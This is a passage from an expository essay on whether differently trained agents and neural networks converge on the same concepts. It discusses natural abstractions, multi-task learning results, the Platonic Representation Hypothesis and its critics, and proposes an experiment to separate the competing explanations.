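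Real minds always face such limits, so this is probably the normal case. The bias of any one goal may disappear, but the bias of the whole mix remains. People with similar needs may agree because their mixes are similar, and a very different kind of mind may have a very different mix.

### How far the results meet Harwood's proposals

To test the idea in *Abstractions are not Natural* that small changes in goals make only small changes to concepts, researchers need to measure both. Existing results go part of the way. Berke's group compared goals by how much their payoffs overlap, and Grimm's group counted how many goals are new and not mixtures of earlier ones. But the simulations test only whether perception is veridical, and the planning results show only how much of a model is still free to vary, so neither measures how different two agents' concepts are.

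The pixel board gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose you change the first player's target into the second's one square at a time, 18 squares in all, and reward short programs. After three changes, the shortest program is probably "halves, except for these three squares". Around the ninth change, "a rim and a middle, with exceptions" becomes the shorter description, and the concept would switch abruptly. Small changes leave the main concept alone, as Harwood's colleague hoped, but only up to that point.

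Harwood wanted a theorem that agents fail at goals that don't fit the natural abstractions, and the windy board is close to an example of it. A player that wants a black top half and a white bottom half still gets all 36 points, because the wind never moves a tile out of its quarter. The player with the rim goal can again do no better than an all-white board, which scores 20, barely above chance. If the wind instead shuffled tiles within the rim and within the middle, the player with the rim goal would get 36 points and the other player could get only 18. On both boards, the wind rather than the players' wishes determines which goals are achievable.

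The published theorems don't prove Harwood's proposal. Richens and colleagues prove a result with a similar form, that success over a wide range of long goals requires an accurate model of the environment. But they also point out that an agent with such a model can work out how to pursue any well-defined goal. An accurate model of the original board, where no wind blows, would help a player with the strangest target as much as one with a simple target. The theorem Harwood wants would have to start from what noise destroys and prove that an agent pursuing goals about the lost details does little better than chance. The argument about distant goals shows that such details can't help an agent, but nobody has yet turned it into a bound on how well an agent that cares about them can do.

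## What trained neural networks show about goals and representations

Theorems about agents with many goals show what a competent agent must know, but not how a real learner arranges that knowledge. Researchers can study this arrangement by looking inside neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. For each input, such as a photograph, a layer produces a list of numbers called its representation of that input. If Wentworth is right, networks that become broadly capable by pursuing different goals should end up with similar representations.

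The two most relevant training methods are multi-task and self-supervised training. In multi-task training, one network learns several tasks at once and uses most of its layers for all of them, so what those layers contain has to serve every task. In self-supervised training, a network learns from raw data by predicting hidden parts of it, such as the next word of a text or the missing patches of a photograph. Nobody has to label the data or choose a task for the network.

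### Recovering hidden variables from many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used artificial data, so they knew what there was to find. Each example had five hidden variables. One network scrambled them into a pattern across hundreds of units, with only about 4% of the units active at a time. Another network saw only the scrambled pattern and had to answer several yes-or-no questions about each example. Each question split the space of hidden variables in two with a flat boundary at a random angle, so the answer was yes whenever

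a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅ > 0.

The researchers then asked whether the five variables could be read off the last layer before the output. They fitted a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of the units' activity, on half of the range of examples and tested it on the other half. The test is strict because the decoder would fail on the second half if the network had merely memorised answers. Johnston and Fusi call a representation that passes this test "abstract". Others call it "disentangled", which avoids confusion with abstraction in Wentworth's sense.

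After training on one task, the representation collapsed onto a line that held the answer to that task and little else. After training on two tasks, it lay mostly in a plane. The table shows how many tasks it took before a decoder could classify new examples with over 90% accuracy, and how many before it could predict over 80% of the variation in the hidden variables.

| Kind of task | Tasks needed for sorting | Tasks needed for predicting values |
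|---|---|---|
| Random flat boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Boundaries that make one answer commoner than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Questions that apply to only half of the examples | 14 | 14 |
| Only one answer given for each training example | 11 | 14 |

A handful of tasks is enough because training pushes the last layer towards a copy of the answers. If two tasks have boundaries with directions a and b (each of length 1), their answers have a correlation of 1 − (2/π) arccos(a·b), or about (2/π) a·b when a·b is small. For a·b = 0.3, the exact correlation is 0.194 and the approximation is 0.191. The answers are therefore related in nearly the same way as the boundaries, and P tasks fill about as many dimensions as the smaller of P and 5. From the sixth task on, each new task is a mixture of earlier ones and adds very little.

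The results were similar, though weaker in places, when the inputs were pictures of chairs and simple shapes and the tasks concerned position, size or rotation. They also held for networks that learned from rewards instead of correct answers. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) had already reported that networks seem to become more disentangled when their tasks share layers.

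Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result. Their agent receives a series of noisy observations and keeps estimating the probability that the answer to each question is yes. Suppose that there are at least as many tasks as hidden variables, that the boundaries point in enough different directions, and that the agent's probabilities are the best possible. The best estimate of the hidden variables is then

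(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ( (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b ).

Here C and b are the directions and positions of the boundaries, σ is the size of the noise, t is the number of observations and p is the agent's list of probabilities. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. If σ is 0.2 and the agent has made four observations, one standard error is 0.1, so a probability of 84% means that the example lies about 0.1 beyond the boundary. Enough of these distances fix all the hidden variables, just as a person's distances from two adjoining walls fix where they are standing on the floor. So an agent that gives the right probabilities contains an estimate of the hidden variables, whether or not anyone trained it to estimate them.

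The proof only works if the inputs are noisy. Without noise, a good agent is certain of every answer, so its answers are all zeros and ones and contain no information about distance. Networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained on noise-free inputs did not learn a map of the hidden variables. Training with more noise gave better maps, and training on three tasks with more noise could work as well as training on about twelve with less.

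The basic experiment had two hidden variables. A reader fitted on three quarters of the range predicted 96% of the variation in the remaining quarter, almost as much as a reader fitted on the whole range. With more hidden variables, networks did badly whenever they had fewer tasks than variables. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did almost perfectly as soon as they had as many tasks as variables.

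### What the tasks have to have in common

In both studies the researchers chose the hidden variables first and then wrote tasks that were simple functions of them. The agreement between networks therefore depends on the goals having a common structure, and Johnston and Fusi also tested goals without one. They split the range of each of the five variables in two, which gives 32 compartments, and for each task they randomly assigned every compartment to yes or no. Networks trained on 15 such tasks did not recover the variables, as we would expect from the random goals on the pixel board.

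But a minority of structured goals was enough, since networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks still recovered the variables when they also had to learn more than 45 of the random ones. The structured tasks all reinforce the same five directions, while each random task reinforces its own. This is encouraging for Wentworth, since most real agents have some peculiar goals along with their ordinary ones.

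The same work also gives the critics some support. Johnston and Fusi expect an animal whose tasks use only three of five variables to arrange those three neatly in its brain and keep information about the other two in a tangled form. Vafidis and colleagues likewise say that richer tasks give a finer-grained picture of the world. So the mix of goals still determines which variables a learner makes easy to use and how many it distinguishes.

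Neither study gives much evidence on whether concepts come from a short list. A network that represents a gear's speed and temperature in perpendicular directions also represents their sum and difference in perpendicular directions, and tasks that divide the space at random angles don't favor either pair. Johnston and Fusi chose a test that is unaffected by such mixing, partly because brains mix variables too. In Vafidis and colleagues' networks, single units responded to both variables. Two networks could therefore represent the same two-dimensional space without both having the concept of temperature.

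### Prediction is also a goal

Even a network that learns by filling in missing data has a goal, because its score depends on a measure of error. That measure determines which details the network can neglect. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next frame of a tennis match, at 224 by 224 pixels, by minimising the average error per pixel. A ball that covers 25 pixels takes up 0.05% of the frame. A network with too little capacity to predict everything would do better to use it on the crowd, whereas a player needs to see the ball and can ignore the crowd.

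A network with more capacity can track both. Experiments can test whether the bias fades as networks grow, and the best-known evidence comes from comparing networks trained in quite different ways.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering whatever casts them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the project began in early 2023, when larger networks trained on more data were getting better at many tasks and it was unclear why.

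Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. If each new task ruled out nine tenths of the remaining representations, three tasks would leave one in a thousand. They add that larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, whereas two small ones may miss it in different ways.

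The argument shows that the set of adequate representations shrinks, but not that the remaining ones are similar. An encrypted copy of an adequate representation still contains all the information the tasks require. Networks don't form such representations because their output layers can only take weighted sums of the units, so the information has to be in a form that weighted sums can extract. Some of the pressure to form similar representations therefore comes from how people build networks.

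Huh and colleagues compare two networks by giving both the same set of inputs. For each input, they list the ten or so others that each network represents as most similar, and count how many appear on both lists. If three of ten match on average, the score is 0.3. This method avoids matching units one by one, which would be impossible for networks of different sizes.

They applied this to 78 vision networks with varied designs, objectives and training data. Networks that did well on more of a standard set of visual tasks were more like one another than weak networks were. The same study then compared vision networks with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision network represented as similar. Language models that matched vision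 networks more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Some earlier work bears more directly on objectives. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple adapter to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. A network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise scenes still worked when joined, though early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the goal mainly affects the layers near the output. In 2021 Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained by self-supervision closely matched networks trained on human labels.

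However, further training on a narrow goal can make a network's general representations less similar to those of other networks. Networks that had learned to match pictures with captions agreed especially well with language models, but their agreement fell after they were trained to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories.

### How much agreement survives better measurement

Later tests cast doubt on the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is the width of a layer, meaning its number of units. Suppose two layers of 4,096 units each respond at random to 1,024 inputs. Any correlation between a unit in the first layer and a unit in the second will be tiny and due to chance. But there are almost 17 million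 such pairs, and scores that add up the squares of these correlations can end up far from zero.

The other reason is that networks have many layers. Researchers often don't know which ones to compare, so they compare them all and report the best match. For two networks with 30 and 40 layers, that means 1,200 comparisons, and the best of so many scores can be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. Many times over, they randomly re-paired pictures with captions and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then took the score that only 5% of shuffled results exceeded as the new zero. If that threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14, and a raw score of 0.28 becomes 0.

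They repeated the comparison of vision and language on 204 pairs of networks. The language models were early ones such as BLOOM and LLaMA, far weaker than those of 2026. The table shows how closely each score followed the language model's ability.

| What the score compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pattern of similarities (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
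| Overall shape, after rotating one to fit the other (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The agreement about neighbours survived, and a comparison of video networks with language models gave the same pattern. Agreement about distances did not survive, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on a common geometry. Huh and colleagues had relied mainly on nearest neighbours, so their central finding stands in this weaker form.

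Agreement about nearest neighbours is good evidence that two networks share fine distinctions, but weak evidence that they share broad categories. Suppose two networks both group photographs into tight clusters of dogs, wolves and cats, with hundreds in each cluster and the same arrangement inside it. One network places the dogs beside the wolves, and the other places them beside the cats. Every photograph has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so the agreement score is perfect. But if each network had room for only two concepts, one would group dogs with wolves and the other would group dogs with cats.

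*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this contrast leaves it unclear how to interpret strong local but weak global agreement. It measures relations and distances separately at both scales, so that a difference between scales can't be mistaken for a difference between relations and distances.

Other critics think the hypothesis is too vague to test until its supporters say which differences between representations count. One network might represent the same facts as another, but with every axis stretched or rotated. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that whether two networks count as the same depends on which changes are allowed. If any reversible linear change is allowed and a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, almost any two networks count as the same, because such a change can turn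 either representation into the other. If only rotations are allowed, networks with different widths and objectives will generally count as different. The shared-plane problem in the experiments on hidden variables is a small example, since whether two networks there have the same representation depends on whether the axes matter.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between ability and similarity appears only for the nearest-neighbour measure. It also notes that a representation depends on both the network and its input data. The choice of test inputs therefore affects the score too. For example, if half of the test pictures show animals and half show lorries, any two networks that can tell them apart will seem quite similar. If all the pictures show sparrows, the same two networks might seem to have little in common.

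Finding that networks' representations agree doesn't show that reality explains the agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data line up but calls the platonic reading unmotivated, partly on the grounds that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying representations through the tasks they serve. Shuffling largely controls for chance agreement, but it can't show whether real agreement comes from the world or from something else the networks share.

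### Networks that settle for the first solution

Good performance doesn't guarantee a tidy representation. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose pictures they like and the site makes small random changes to breed new ones. The researchers trained others to copy the same pictures by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error.

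The bred and trained networks drew matching pictures but differed internally. In a bred network that draws a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth. In the trained copy, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that matched no feature of a skull. Kumar and his colleagues call this disorder a fractured, entangled representation and worry that large networks have it too.

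This is a clear counterexample to the idea that equal performance brings equal representations, though on a tiny scale. Each copy had one goal, to reproduce one picture. The bred network descended from a long line of networks that people had kept because they liked the quite different pictures those networks made, so in a sense its history contained many goals. The comparison is therefore compatible with the results on multi-task training, but it also shows that how a network developed can matter as much as its final output.

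Charlie Steiner, who thinks there are too many natural abstractions, argues that networks might miss many of them because training does little to make a network find a second way to solve a problem. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can tell them apart by the colour of the ground. The signal that drives learning is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At the start p is 0.5. Once the colour of the ground has raised it to 0.99, the signal is fifty times weaker, so training does little to teach the network about humps. Which feature the network finds first may depend on its random starting state.

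Steiner calls this laziness and thinks that people are lazy too. It isn't always a fault, because searching for every possible solution takes a lot of computation. Designers can push a network to explore more, but it may lose its old method after finding a better one. He distinguishes concepts that are merely useful to many agents from those that are indispensable for some task. A network that lacks an indispensable concept makes measurable errors, so training will supply it. He suspects that concepts like "discrete object" are indispensable and that "human values" is not.

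Wentworth answered that he means something between the two. A natural abstraction should be one that systems converge on when local selection pressures shape them, as gradient descent shapes networks and natural selection shapes animals. A search that proceeds by small steps cannot reach every useful concept, and a concept can be natural without being indispensable.

This makes laziness part of the theory, since a concept that lazy learners reliably skip isn't natural in his sense. "Natural" could then come to mean whatever networks converge on. The definition avoids this as long as it covers more than one kind of selection, because it then predicts that different kinds will produce the same concepts. Breeding and gradient descent both work by small steps, but they gave different results on the skull. Wentworth could reply that drawing one skull doesn't require general ability, which he had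 also made a condition when he answered Harwood. The cow example is harder to set aside, because broadly trained networks can still rely on background scenery when it is usually a good clue.

### The human-made data that networks share

The physics-trained critic who doubted that instruments free us from the limits of our senses accepts that networks are converging. In her 2026 essay, she attributes this to their shared source of data, arguing that large collections of web pages, encyclopedia articles, pictures and code are different samples of the human internet. People photograph what they find worth photographing and write about the same things, so a vision network and a language model that learn about cars are both learning how people deal with cars.

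She adds that these data mostly describe things of roughly human size, and that neural networks share a tendency toward simple, smooth solutions. Together the three factors would lead networks to one region of possible representations, but there may be others. A network trained only on data about the large-scale structure of the universe might end up in a different region.

This explains the agreement between pictures and captions well, without any claim about the ultimate structure of reality. It also explains why better networks agree more, since they would learn more of the same human patterns. Huh and colleagues make the same predictions here, so their main results can't show which explanation is right.

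Defenders can answer that the world affects networks through human data. People write about cows and camels as separate animals because the animals differ, so a network that picks up the distinction from text has learned something true about animals. This is plausible for cows but less so for the many things that interest people only because of how people live, such as manners or fashion. The disagreement is about how much of what networks learn would remain without human data.

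Some kinds of agreement don't require shared culture. Johnston and Fusi's networks recovered the same hidden variables from artificial data that contained no photographs or sentences. But people chose those variables and wrote tasks to suit them, so human goals still shaped the result.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change when an agent acts, in five simulated environments with tasks such as steering through a maze, pushing a block or moving a rope. The part that made predictions always had the same design, but it received its pictures through different vision networks, which stayed fixed during this training. The vision networks had learned by different methods, including filling in missing patches of pictures and matching pictures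 with captions.

As training went on, most of the predictors became more alike in which situations they represented as similar. This agreement usually fell at first, relative to agreement between the vision networks, and then often rose again over ten rounds of training. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks during this time, so the increase was not simply inherited from those networks. Li and colleagues also spliced layers from one predictor into another through a small adapter, with limited loss of planning ability across several pairs.

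ResNet's predictor stayed unlike those of the other models throughout. ResNet is a vision network with an older design that scans a picture through small windows, while all the others were transformers. It was also the worst planner in most environments, so lack of ability could explain the difference. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the larger transformer-based models, which scored 72% to 74%, and its predictor still differed from the rest. Two models can thus be about equally good at a task, in the same world and with the same objective, and represent it differently because people built them differently.

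Every model in that study predicted the future from camera pictures, and the vision networks had all learned from photographs taken by people. The result is good evidence that predicting the same world can make some networks' representations more similar, but it doesn't separate the influence of the world from that of a shared sense and a shared history.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

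A better test would place many agents in one environment, with different senses, unrelated objectives and no earlier training on human data. The environment could be a workshop containing objects that roll, ring and give off heat. Each agent could have sonar, a heat sense or an electric sense like that of certain fish, and its objective could be to collect heavy objects, avoid moving ones or keep its own temperature steady. Combining each sense with each objective would give nine kinds of agent.

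Of the 36 pairs of agents, nine share only a sense, nine share only an objective, and eighteen share neither. Researchers would record every agent's representation of the same moments, correct the scores by shuffling, and compare the three groups.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Pairs that share neither agree clearly, and agree more as the agents become more capable | The world singles out the concepts |
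| Only pairs that share an objective agree | Goals determine the concepts |
| Only pairs that share a sense agree | Senses determine the concepts |
| All pairs agree far less than networks trained on photographs and text | Human-made data account for much of the agreement seen so far |

Partial agreement between pairs that share neither would be unsurprising because, as Huh and colleagues note, different sensors can capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour. The useful comparison is how quickly agreement grows with ability. Given the behaviour of ResNet, researchers would also have to repeat the test with several network designs and measure broad categories as well as nearest neighbours. They would have to judge ability on tasks other than the training objective, since Wentworth's claim covers only agents with general abilities.

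None of the experiments above does all this. Johnston and Fusi varied the tasks but built their networks' inputs from a few variables they had chosen. Huh and colleagues compared networks with different objectives, but people had made the data. Li and colleagues kept the objective and the kind of sensor fixed.

A simulated workshop would still reflect human choices, because somebody has to choose its objects and the laws they obey. If its programmers store each object's weight and temperature as separate numbers, agents that find those two variables may only be recovering the programmers' concepts. Recordings of a real place would avoid this problem. A seismometer, a radar and a chemical sensor in the same forest would give three networks very different data about one world that nobody designed, though people would still have chosen the instruments.
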